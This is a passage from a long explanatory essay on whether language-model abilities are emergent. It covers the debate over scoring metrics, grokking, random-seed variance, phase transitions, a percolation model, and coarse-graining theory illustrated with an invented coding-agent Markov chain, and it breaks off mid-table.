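The step from 0.3 to 0.5 is a large improvement in the model, but it barely changes the exact-match score. At p = 0.3, a tester would need about 170,000 questions to expect one correct answer, so a benchmark of ordinary length would show a score of zero. The much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.98 adds 47 percentage points to the score.

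The addition figures fit this pattern. If we treat every answer as three digits, each with the same independent probability of being right, the scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters correspond to digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Model size doubles about 1.1 times over the first interval and 3.75 times over the second, so digit accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 13. By this estimate, progress was slightly slower during the jump from 8 to 80 per cent than before it. The calculation is simplified, since digits in a sum are not independent. But Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found a similar gradual improvement when they used metrics that gave credit for partly correct digit sequences.

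Gaps between model sizes add to the effect. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a nonlinear metric such as xⁿ looks like sudden emergence when researchers sample only a few points on the curve. The addition data include no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and a model with 60 billion might well have scored somewhere in the middle.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers could make small, compounding gains look like emergence. On six tasks, they also found that the loss on the correct answer fell with scale even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

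### Replies to the metric argument

Multiple-choice tests are a harder case for the sceptics, since the answer may be a single letter. But the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored several such tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest).

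Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a model's Brier score can improve without the model understanding the questions any better. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives 70 per cent to the first option and 10 per cent to each of the others has an average Brier penalty of 1.02. A model that gives 25 per cent to every option has a penalty of 0.75. That is an improvement of about a quarter, though both models ignore the questions. Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to metrics that measure only the probability of the correct option. A model that merely learns to answer with a letter will raise that probability, along with the probabilities of the wrong letters.

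Partial credit for digits has its own weakness, which *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with the sum 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by one, so a metric that averages the errors over the digits rates them equally, even though 22 is wrong by 1 and 11 is wrong by 10. One can always find some quantity that rises smoothly, so the metric argument succeeds only where that quantity measures progress on the task.

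Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes, including 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and plotted performance against training loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under continuous metrics. They therefore redefined emergent abilities as those that are present in models with lower loss but absent from models with higher loss.

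Defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size is an improvement, because it treats a small model trained for a long time and a larger one trained briefly alike when both reach the same loss. It also counters the claim that every jump comes from a discontinuous metric. But the definition still depends on the shape of a curve, so it gives the loss at which something changed without identifying what changed inside the model.

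### Progress that the score hides

Researchers have looked inside networks during abrupt improvements, most thoroughly in very small networks. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, performs poorly on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. Zhilin Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats grokking as a model case for claims of emergence.

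A typical grokking task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can memorise a table of such sums, or it can learn a compact rule that turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150, which add up to 420 degrees. That is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that their network had learned a version of this rule, built from waves of different frequencies. Zhilin Zhao recounts that researchers can track the components of this circuit, which develop before accuracy on new sums visibly jumps.

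Boaz Barak and colleagues found a related kind of hidden progress in 2022, in tasks based on parity. For example, an input might have 50 bits, with a correct label that depends only on whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. A learner that knows only two of those bits still has to guess the label, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Training gradually built up many weak signals about the relevant bits while accuracy stayed flat, rather than searching blindly for the right set. Accuracy rose only when the signals were strong enough for the output layer to use.

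These results are a problem for both camps. The sudden rise in accuracy was a bad guide to when the structure formed, because it came late in a process that had been under way for some time. But the rise was more than an artefact of scoring, since the grokking network had acquired a new way of computing its answers.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large language models. Grokking experiments mostly train a network repeatedly on small algorithmic datasets. Lubana and colleagues note that emergence research generally concerns models that rarely see the same example twice, and doubt that explanations involving a phase of perfect memorisation will apply to those models.

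### Different random seeds, different curves

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Large training runs are so expensive that a scaling curve usually shows only one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what the curves would look like with many runs at each size.

Researchers trained small transformers (the type of network used in language models) with hundreds of different random seeds. In one task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. At many network sizes, most runs either generalised well to the longer numbers or failed, with few in between. In a related counting task, performance jumped sharply with size for one seed but rose almost in a straight line for another, even though both used the same data and training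 settings.

Gradual change can appear as a jump when results fall into two clusters. In an invented example, successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and the share of successes rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
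| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

Two in five of the second-smallest models already have the ability. But a team that trained one model per size would most likely see a jump from 5 to 90 per cent at some size, and might conclude that the ability needs a model at least that large.

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The two clusters remained. They also found one abrupt change across the whole population of runs. Networks with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successes appeared once the networks had three layers. This minimum capacity is a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which a typical run succeeded.

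To test larger models without training them from scratch, the team took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They scrambled the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training 80 times for each mixture of data. The mixtures combined news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent exam questions, all 80 scored about 25 per cent or more. The larger model reached that score every time with just 10 per cent exam questions. The split at 10 per cent also appeared in the loss, and the probability of such a pattern arising from a single cluster was below 1 in 1,000 in a statistical test.

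Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average. Much of this "breakthrough" consisted of learning to reply with a valid letter. The experiment is good evidence that random variation can produce jumps, but it provides little evidence about the sudden acquisition of knowledge. Scrambling two layers of an already trained model is also a limited substitute for training 80 models from scratch.

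*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the work to models trained in full, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared sharply when a model learned the core attention patterns for the task, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on as it processes the current one. The timing varied at random. Here the sharp rise does coincide with an identifiable change inside the network, but the scale at which it happens is partly random.

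In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) takes sensitivity to small differences as a reason to believe in emergence. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth can alter the result as much as replacing all the starting weights at random. He argues that debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because neural networks are complex nonlinear systems whose abilities come from interactions among simple parts, as in physics and biology. He may well be right that a steep curve is the wrong thing to argue about. However, sensitivity explains why individual runs differ, but it doesn't show that any of them has a simpler description. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the share of successful runs was far more orderly than any single run.

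### Jumps without emergence, and emergence without jumps

Even a real jump in ability, with every measurement problem solved, doesn't prove that anything emerged. Krakauer and colleagues showed this with the program that was missing its control loop. Similarly, a ten-step payroll program may print no correct payslips with nine steps written and all of them with the tenth, although the programmer planned every step. A task that needs several skills at once is similar, because success depends on having all of them.

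Fluid dynamics predicts a flow from a few bulk properties without following every particle. Krakauer and colleagues count this as emergence, although it doesn't require any abrupt change.

A fluid's density, like the temperature of a gas, becomes more reliable as the number of molecules grows, because the fluctuations shrink. Density doesn't suddenly appear at a critical number of molecules, so a researcher who accepted only jumps as evidence of emergence would find none here, however many molecules they added.

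So a jump is neither sufficient nor necessary for emergence. Like surprise, it can still be a useful clue about where to look for a change in organisation.

### Phase transitions and order parameters

Wei and colleagues use the term "phase transition", which suggests that a jump is more than a clue to emergence. In physics, the term implies that a system has become organised in a new way, and physicists can establish that it has.

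They vary one quantity, the control variable, and measure another, the order parameter, which tracks how the new organisation forms. In a piece of iron, the control variable is temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms align. Each atom behaves like a tiny magnet. Above about 770 °C the atoms point in all directions and their magnetic effects cancel out, and below that temperature they begin to line up.

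As iron cools below 770 °C, its magnetisation grows continuously from zero. Physicists call this a second-order transition, unlike first-order transitions such as boiling, where density changes discontinuously. So even in physics, a phase transition doesn't require a jump in the order parameter.

Krakauer and colleagues list several ways in which jumps in language models differ from phase transitions in physics. It isn't clear that abilities have distinct phases, since some jumps become smooth curves under another metric. Physical transitions also typically have a one-dimensional control variable, such as temperature, while "scale" can mean an enormous quantity of text, billions of weights, or both. In Wei and colleagues' own table, two DeepMind models, one with 280 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion, got above chance on versions of the MMLU exam at the same training compute.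 Their thresholds are therefore in the same place on a graph against compute but far apart on a graph against model size.

The most serious difference concerns internal structure. The atoms in magnetised iron are known to have lined up, but a jump in accuracy does not establish the internal reorganisation that Krakauer and colleagues require. They are more persuaded by work in preparation by Guth and Ménard on image-processing networks, in which a peak in the loss on test data coincides with a change in the statistical pattern of the network's weights from one mathematical form to another. The peak alone would not have persuaded them, since ordinary regression can produce one too.

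Some researchers think the physics of phase transitions applies quite literally. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's model of grokking, in which memorising and generalising are two competing stable states. As training conditions change, the generalising state becomes the more stable one, and the network switches abruptly. Hong and Hong trained a small model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and report a transition from fragments to coherent words that was not visible in the loss. They propose the coherence of words as an order parameter. But one tiny model is weak evidence for a general law, and they cite a review that cautions against taking "phase transition" literally for systems so far from thermal equilibrium.

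### The percolation model

Lubana and colleagues make the best case for sharp transitions, because they specify what has to form. Under their definition, a capability is emergent with scale if three conditions hold:

- performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly;
- several tasks improve nonlinearly at the same time;
- the model learns a structure underlying its data that is instrumental to the capability, and the improvement correlates with learning that structure.

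Only the first condition concerns the steepness of a single curve. They write that "what is emergent is a structure", while people observe the change in capabilities.

To test the idea, they invented a language whose structure they knew completely. It had a grammar, 900 entities (such as "man" or "telephone") and 18,000 properties (such as "tall" or "walks"), divided into ten classes. Rules governed which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. They trained a small GPT-style network to produce valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones, and build sentences from given words. The network received new sentences at every training step.

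The network learned in three phases. It picked up the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its score on the rules for combining subjects, verbs and objects jumped from near zero to perfect, and shortly afterwards it suddenly got better at both unscrambling and building sentences. The loss dropped at the same points, so the scoring rule did not cause the jumps.

In the third phase, the network learned which descriptions fit which entities. At first it scored a little over 10 per cent, about what it would get by guessing among ten classes. Lubana and colleagues calculated that memorising the pairs it had seen in the roughly 10,000 steps before this phase could have raised its score to 20 per cent at most. It later reached 30 to 35 per cent, which they take as evidence that it was inferring pairs it had never seen.

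To explain this last transition, they used percolation theory, which describes how isolated clusters join up as links are added to a network. Here, an entity and a property are linked if they have appeared together in the training data. If the data link "lawyer" to "stoic", "stoic" to "man" and "man" to "tall", the model could follow that path to infer that a lawyer can be tall. Without a path, it has no basis for the inference.

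With E entities and K properties, and links placed at random, a large connected cluster forms when the number of links passes roughly √(E × K). Take 1,000 of each, which makes a million possible pairs and a threshold of 1,000 links. In large graphs of this kind, the share of entities and properties in the biggest cluster grows as follows:

| Links seen | Share of entities and properties in the biggest cluster | Share of all pairs joined by a path |
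|---|---|---|
| 900 | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| 1,100 | 18% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 64% |

With 2,000 links, the data contain only 0.2 per cent of the possible pairs, yet almost two thirds of all pairs are connected. Like magnetisation, the cluster grows continuously from zero, but fast once it starts.

The model predicts that if the number of properties quadruples, the network should need twice as many steps to start generalising, because the threshold grows with the square root of that number. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this scaling in the network's choice of valid descriptions. For unscrambling, however, the required steps grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties would require eight times as many steps. They have no explanation for that exponent, which moved close to 2 when they doubled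 the number of entities.

The theory thus passed one quantitative test and left another result unexplained, which is more testing than most accounts of emergent abilities have undergone. But Lubana and colleagues had a large advantage because they wrote the grammar themselves and knew its structures. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary text, and they leave applying the theory to real language models for future work.

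### Emergence as a limit

Zhilin Zhao's monograph offers a more general definition that makes explicit the choices behind a scaling curve. An "ability observable" is a model's average score on a set of questions. It is defined by a series of models indexed by some scale s, a distribution of questions or tasks that depends on a condition λ, and a scoring rule, and changing any of these gives a different observable. Whether a prompt includes worked examples also matters, since part of what looks like a new ability in large models may be a better use of such examples.

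An observable is a candidate for emergence if its curve is smooth for every finite model but approaches, as the models grow, a limit that changes sharply at some critical value of λ. Suppose λ measures the diversity of the tasks in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models go from memorising tasks to solving new ones at λ = 0.5. If the score follows a simple S-shaped curve whose steepness, s, increases with model size, it might climb from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of 0.44 when s is 10, 0.044 when s is 100 and 0.0044 when s is 1,000. None of these curves has a true jump, so the evidence for emergence is that the rise narrows in a regular way as the models grow. A researcher could use this pattern to predict the width for the next model before training it.

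Under the definition, averaging scores on easy and hard questions can also create a false jump, independently of the scoring rule. For example, a benchmark may contain equal numbers of each. If scores on the easy half go 60, 50, 40, 40 as models grow, while scores on the hard half go 10, 20, 30, 50, the average goes 35, 35, 35, 45. The average rises only at the largest model, even though performance on the hard questions improved at every step.

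Zhilin Zhao says that meeting this definition does not establish a new mechanism. Zhao reserves the term "mechanistic emergence" for cases where an internal mechanism predicts the ability and differs in kind from what smaller models use. Even showing that real language models meet the definition is difficult, because there are few models at the largest scales, and they differ in data, architecture and training method as well as size.

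### What an order parameter adds

A steep curve shows that a score changed. An order parameter measures whatever is supposed to have formed and is defined separately from the score, so it can show that a researcher's explanation for the change is wrong.

Suppose someone claims that the leap to 80 per cent on three-digit addition happened because the model learned to carry. The sum 123 + 456 needs no carrying, while 178 + 456 needs two carries. A simple order parameter would be the model's accuracy on digits that depend on a carry, compared with its accuracy on digits that do not.

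If the claim is right, accuracy on the carry-dependent digits should be poor in the small models and catch up with the other digits around the point where the overall score rises sharply. Other tasks that involve carrying, such as adding prices or four-digit numbers, should improve at about the same time. If both kinds of digit improve together at a steady pace, the p¹⁰ explanation is enough and there is no reason to think anything was reorganised. The overall score alone would look the same in both cases.

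An order parameter can also give advance warning. In modular addition, researchers could measure the components of the circuit while accuracy on new sums was still flat. In the invented language, how well the network had learned the grammar and word rules roughly indicated when the other tasks would improve. Monitoring such a quantity would therefore be a better way to watch for a dangerous ability than waiting for the score to change. But the right quantity is hard to find because researchers have to guess which structure matters, and so far they have mostly succeeded in settings small enough for them to know the answer in advance.

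## Predictive leverage: when a coarser description forecasts well

An order parameter, like any other macro-variable, gives useful warning only if it forecasts something besides itself. A coarser description can forecast well only if the details it leaves out make little difference to the outcome. This is unusual, because throwing away information normally makes forecasts worse.

### The commuting diagram

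Carroll and Parola state the requirement in terms of two theories. The micro theory has a set of states and a rule for how they change, and so does the macro theory. A coarse-graining connects them. A forecaster who knows the present micro state can reach a future macro state by two routes: coarse-grain now and apply the macro rule, or apply the micro rule and coarse-grain at the end. The macro theory emerges from the micro theory if both routes lead to the same macro state. In symbols, where Φ is the coarse-graining and a is a micro state,

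Φ(micro rule applied to a) = macro rule applied to Φ(a)

Mathematicians call a drawing of the two routes a commuting diagram.

Suppose two trolleys of equal mass start at 0 and 4 metres on a frictionless track and roll in the same direction at 1 and 3 metres per second. The macro state is the position and velocity of their centre of mass, which starts at 2 metres and moves at 2 metres per second, so the macro rule puts it at 4 metres one second later. The micro calculation puts the trolleys at 1 and 7 metres, which also average 4. If a spring connects the trolleys, their separate paths become complicated, but the spring's forces on them cancel out, so the centre still arrives at 4 metres and the macro rule can leave out the spring.

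The coarse-graining has to stay fixed over time. Otherwise anyone could make the routes agree by redefining the macro states after every step. But Carroll and Parola allow the agreement to be approximate and to hold only under certain conditions. Fluid mechanics, for example, works only when there are enough particles.

Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, use the same diagram and measure the error as the largest gap between the endpoints of the two routes. They also point out that leaving out details can turn a deterministic micro rule into a probabilistic macro rule, while averaging over many random parts can produce a macro rule that is almost deterministic.

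Carroll and Parola sort emergence into types according to how the macro theory relates to the parts of the system:

| Type | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The routes agree, whether or not the micro theory divides the system into parts | Classical mechanics as a limit of quantum mechanics |
| 1a | Each macro object consists of a local group of micro parts, and a short formula defines it | The Earth's centre of mass |
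| 1b | Each macro object is local, but no short formula defines it | A glider in the Game of Life |
| 2 | Macro variables or interactions are not local at the micro level | A treaty between states |

The quantum case needs its own type because the wave function of several particles generally doesn't split into one piece per particle. If it splits at least nearly this way and each piece stays concentrated in a small region, the particles' average positions and momenta approximately follow Newton's laws.

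The division between 1a and 1b depends on how briefly the coarse-graining can be defined, rather than on surprise. A short formula gives the Earth's centre of mass from the positions and masses of its particles, whereas a definition of a glider can't be much shorter than a list of the cells that make it up. The difference is one of degree, but it doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. It also affects how much memory and computation a forecast needs, since someone who predicts with gliders has to store and recognise their shapes.

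A treaty can affect what many governments do, but it isn't located in any particular group of atoms. Carroll and Parola say mental states are similar, since they depend on the whole brain rather than a local cluster of neurons. A persona direction spread over thousands of activations is probably closer to this type than to a glider. The micro facts fix the macro state in every type in the table, but not in Type-3 emergence, which would require something new.

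### A four-state example

A Markov chain is a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Suppose an AI coding agent always does one of four things, and its next step follows these invented probabilities:

| Present activity | 1: edits files | 2: runs tests | 3: rereads files | 4: repeats a failed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: edits files | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
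| 2: runs tests | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3: rereads files | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4: repeats a failed command | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

One way to coarse-grain the chain is to call activities 1 and 2 "progressing" and activities 3 and 4 "stuck". An agent that is editing files has a probability of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of still progressing at the next step, and one that is running tests has a probability of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. An agent that is rereading files has a probability of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of staying stuck, and one that is repeating a failed command has a probability of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Within each group, the exact activity therefore makes no difference to the forecast, and the agent follows a two-state chain that stays in the same state with probability 0.9 when progressing and 0.8 when stuck.

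The two-state chain and the full table also agree over longer periods. According to the two-state chain, an agent that is progressing now will be progressing two steps later with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The full table gives the same answer whether the agent starts by editing or testing. But the two-state chain needs only two independent numbers, while the full table needs 12 (the last entry in each row follows from the other three).

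Grouping activities 1 and 3 as handling files and activities 2 and 4 as running commands looks just as natural, but no single two-state chain can reproduce all the resulting probabilities. An agent that is editing will handle files again at the next step with probability 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, while one that is rereading will do so with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The probability of running a command again is 0.6 after a test and 0.8 after a failed command.

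Atay and colleagues restate a theorem by Kemeny and Snell that covers both cases. A grouping is "lumpable" if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) adds that the grouped process is a Markov chain for every possible mix of starting states exactly when the grouping is lumpable.

If a grouping isn't lumpable, the next macro state can depend on earlier macro states as well as the current one. Suppose the agent has been running for a long time and is now handling files. The probability that it will handle files again at the next step is about 82.4 per cent if it was also handling files one step earlier, and 79.9 per cent if it was running a command. The earlier step matters because it is evidence of whether the agent is now editing or rereading.

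There are 15 ways to group four states. One keeps all four separate and another puts them all together. Of the remaining 13, only the division into progressing and stuck is exactly lumpable.

### How much the details still matter

A forecaster rarely needs a macro state to screen off the details completely, so it helps to measure how far it falls short. Atay and colleagues use conditional mutual information. Here, this is the average number of bits by which learning the exact activity reduces surprise about the next group for a forecaster who already knows the present group. They call a macro level informationally closed if this number is zero.

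Over a long run, the agent spends about 49 per cent of its steps editing, 17 per cent testing, 13 per cent rereading and 21 per cent repeating a failed command. From these shares and the transition probabilities, we can calculate the average surprise about the next group:

| What the forecaster knows | Progressing or stuck | Files or commands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the present | 0.918 bits | 0.960 bits |
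| The present group | 0.553 bits | 0.754 bits |
| The exact activity | 0.553 bits | 0.730 bits |

When activities are grouped as progressing or stuck, knowing the exact activity adds no predictive information beyond the group. When they are grouped as files or commands, it adds about 0.02 bits, but the group alone provides roughly nine-tenths of the available information. The files-or-commands grouping is therefore not an exact theory, but it might be good enough for some purposes.

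In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) define the "closure defect" as the worst mismatch between the two routes in the diagram. They call a macro description approximately closed if its defect is within a tolerance that researchers set beforehand.

Predictive leverage requires closure and a macro state that carries information about the future. Closure alone is not enough because, as Liu and Zhang note, a coarse-graining passes consistency tests even if it collapses every micro state into a single macro state. A forecast that the agent will be "doing something" is always right, but it is useless. The progressing/stuck grouping is informative because it cuts the average surprise by 0.365 bits.

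Predictive efficiency, a measure Liu and Zhang take from earlier work, divides this predictive information by the information the forecaster has to store. Recording the agent's exact activity takes 1.79 bits on average, while recording only its group takes 0.92. Both records give 0.365 bits about future groups, so the macro description has an efficiency of 0.40 and the micro description 0.20.

A coarser description can't be more accurate than the full micro description when the forecaster knows all the probabilities and has unlimited computing power, because the macro state is calculated from the micro state and contains no extra information. In practice, forecasters have to estimate probabilities from limited data. In 100 observed steps, the agent would reread files only about 13 times. An estimate of its probability of staying stuck that uses only those steps would typically be off by about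 11 percentage points. The coarser description pools them with the 21 or so steps in which the agent repeats a failed command, and the typical error drops to about 7 points because the estimate uses more data.

### Informational and computational closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare an emergent macro level to software. When a program executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the individual electrons in the computer's transistors. Rosas and colleagues ask when natural systems have similarly self-contained levels.

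They define informational closure as

information in the macro past about the macro future = information in the micro past about the macro future

Adding the micro history must not improve a forecast that can already use the whole history of the macro-variable. If it does, the macro state does not fully screen off the micro details.

Causal states can be used to study what a level computes. Each one groups together all histories that lead to the same forecast. For example, a warning light might never flash twice in a row but otherwise flash half the time. However long its history, it has only two causal states, because the forecast depends only on whether it has just flashed. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the simplest model that predicts the process as well as its full history does.

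A macro process is computationally closed if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the micro process's ε-machine. A scientist who has the micro theory can then get the macro theory by simplifying it, without starting again from data. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure if the macro state is a function of the present micro state, but the reverse doesn't hold.

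Suppose a device tosses a fair coin every second but displays each result one second late. People who see only the display can do no better than guess the next result, so the display's ε-machine has a single state. A single-state machine is trivially a coarse-graining of any other ε-machine, so the display is computationally closed. But anyone who looks inside the device knows the next result before it is displayed, a gain of one bit, so the display isn't informationally closed. Informational closure is therefore more relevant to predictive leverage than computational closure.

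Informational closure can also hold for uninteresting reasons. Pure noise is informationally closed because neither its own past nor anything else in the system helps to predict it. If a system contains two perfect copies of the same process, each copy may look like a separate emergent level. Rosas and colleagues use ε-machines to identify both cases. The ε-machine for noise has only one state. The two copies have equivalent ε-machines, so researchers can avoid counting the same computation twice.

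Rosas and colleagues also define "causal closure", which requires every micro distinction that matters for the macro future to be accessible from the macro level, and prove it equivalent to informational closure. They warn that their causal states support claims about interventions only if researchers observe the whole system. Otherwise, the states are a best guess from the available data, so good forecasts alone do not establish control.

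McKenzie says he is unsure how these forms of closure relate to novelty, his own criterion for emergence. They don't seem to measure novelty, because a process can be informationally closed even if its macro properties are familiar and easy to derive. Someone who thinks emergence requires novelty would therefore need another test.

### Does training rule out emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues apply the idea of screening off to language models. The coarse-grained variables they look for inside a network must explain or predict its behaviour without reference to weights and activations. They say the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

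- Scaling: adding more generic components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, and its new organisation lends itself to a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to become more accurate or efficient.
- Novel bases: the system discovers a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
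- Generalisation: capabilities that arise from one task help to solve different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergent properties. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple parts produce complex behaviour through simple interactions. Quartz generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact, which involves no training. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in large amounts of structured information from a complex environment. Their components also change individually as they adapt, so it is harder to say that any of the resulting structure arose without being supplied by the environment. They conclude that if extensive training "programs" a global property, we would hardly call it emergent.

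This claim conflicts with their own examples if it is meant as a general rule that trained behaviour can't be emergent. They list several knowledge-in phenomena that are widely thought to be emergent, including flocks of birds, insects that coordinate through chemical traces, and networks of neurons that correct errors in a stored memory. Evolution or learning produced the local mechanisms in every case. They also accept the reorganisation that Guth and Ménard found in an image-processing network as an emergent capability, even though it happened during training.

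Their more specific argument is stronger. If the training text already contains nearly everything a model needs, training puts less pressure on the model to form a compact representation of its own. In the extreme case, the model could have an internal counterpart for every external detail, with no coarse-graining.

The clock arithmetic used in grokking experiments shows what this argument can establish. There are 144 possible sums of two hours on a twelve-hour clock. Suppose two networks train on the same 100 sums and get them all right, one by memorising the answers and the other by learning to add angles. On the remaining 44, the memorising network has to guess and gets about 4 right, while the other gets all 44. A researcher can predict the second network's answer to every sum from the description "adding angles", but the memorised list has no comparably short description. Training produced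 both networks, so we can't tell from the fact that they were trained which one has a compact macro description.

The training target still matters. If developers train a chatbot on thousands of polite replies, "polite" may be an excellent macro-variable for predicting what it writes, but the developers specified that pattern, so the working definition doesn't treat it as a candidate for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues are right about cases like this.

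Krakauer and colleagues also cite researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, who found that even in simple contexts a faithful account of a language model's mechanisms seemed to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph. This is evidence against the idea that such models generally work in compact ways. But a complicated mechanism can still have some simple, predictable consequences, as the collisions in a gas do. Krakauer and colleagues themselves note that people often successfully predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires, without knowing any neuroscience.

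### Which patterns are real?

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) gave a general account of such descriptions. According to Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up*, Dennett meant it to justify talk of beliefs and other attitudes within a scientific view of the world. Dennett starts from the "bit map", a complete bit-by-bit record of some data. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

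Suppose a string of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1, except for ten errors. A bit map, which records every digit, takes 1,000 bits. A shorter description could give the rule "alternate 0 and 1" and then list the positions of the errors at about 10 bits each, taking little more than 100 bits in total. If the digits came from fair coin flips instead, almost certainly no description would be much shorter than the string.

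Most cases fall between these extremes. Geometry Matters reproduces a test by Tyler Millhouse that uses six images with increasing amounts of noise. Each image is 65 kilobytes uncompressed, and they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes, so the compressible pattern disappears gradually.

Dennett's other criterion is that a real pattern lets someone predict new cases better than chance. Several patterns in the same data can meet this criterion, because one person may want a simple pattern that leaves a lot of noise and another may want a complicated one that leaves little.

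McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither criterion separates real patterns from bogus ones. We can write any dataset as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder, which we call noise. In sea level data, for example, oceanographers find a broad bulge around the equator due to the Earth's rotation, large hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and smaller variations due to tides, currents and wind. Each pattern leaves a different amount of noise, and oceanographers consider all the patterns informative.

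McAllister objects that compression depends on the noise as well as the pattern. A real cause may leave the same pattern in two experiments, but if other influences differ, a bogus pattern could compress the second dataset better. He objects to prediction because any pattern appears in new data at some level of noise, and calling it unreal because the noise exceeds a chosen level would base a claim about the world on a convention. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

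This conclusion seems too strong. Suppose we write sea heights of 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 metres as the pattern 7, 0, 4 plus the remainder −3.9, 2.9, −1.0. The arithmetic is correct, but I could have chosen 7, 0, 4 before anyone measured the sea. McAllister would say that some combination of causes must have produced the 7, 0, 4 component of the data. It is more natural to say that the remainder makes up for an arbitrary choice of pattern.

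McAllister's objection shows that predictive leverage can't by itself settle what exists. But a test of usefulness can rely on conventions. An engineer who needs forecasts accurate to within 5 per cent can reject a pattern that is off by 30 per cent without claiming that the pattern is unreal. McAllister accepts that success on new data helps track how far a claim extends.

Ladyman sets a stricter standard for what is real. He holds that real patterns are indispensable to generalisations that support prediction and explanation. He adds that scientists normally accept that an object exists only when different kinds of measurement point to it. Physicists and chemists accepted atoms after independent methods agreed on how many there were in a given quantity of matter. By this standard, a persona direction would be more credible if it predicted a model's replies across several different kinds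 of task than if it fitted only the conversations researchers extracted it from.

Ladyman also notes that most scientific patterns discard information permanently. For example, no one can recover the positions of the molecules from a gas law. A compression test for macro descriptions should therefore measure how well they preserve the quantities a forecaster cares about, rather than require them to reproduce every micro detail.

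### Scoring predictive leverage

Suppose researchers want to forecast whether the coding agent will finish each task, and they suspect that the share of its first 50 steps spent stuck is a good macro-variable. They should write down the outcome, the coarse-graining and the smallest worthwhile improvement before they look at the results. The macro-variable must also be available before the outcome. The share of all steps spent stuck would be a poor choice because it isn't known until the task is over.

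The researchers then need held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in choosing or fitting the forecast. Holding out a random tenth of the tasks may not be enough if many are near copies of one another. Holding out whole groups, such as all the tasks from certain software projects, is safer.

An accuracy figure means little without something to compare it with. The following invented results come from held-out tasks, 60 per cent of which the agent finishes:

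| Forecast based on | Numbers used per task | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
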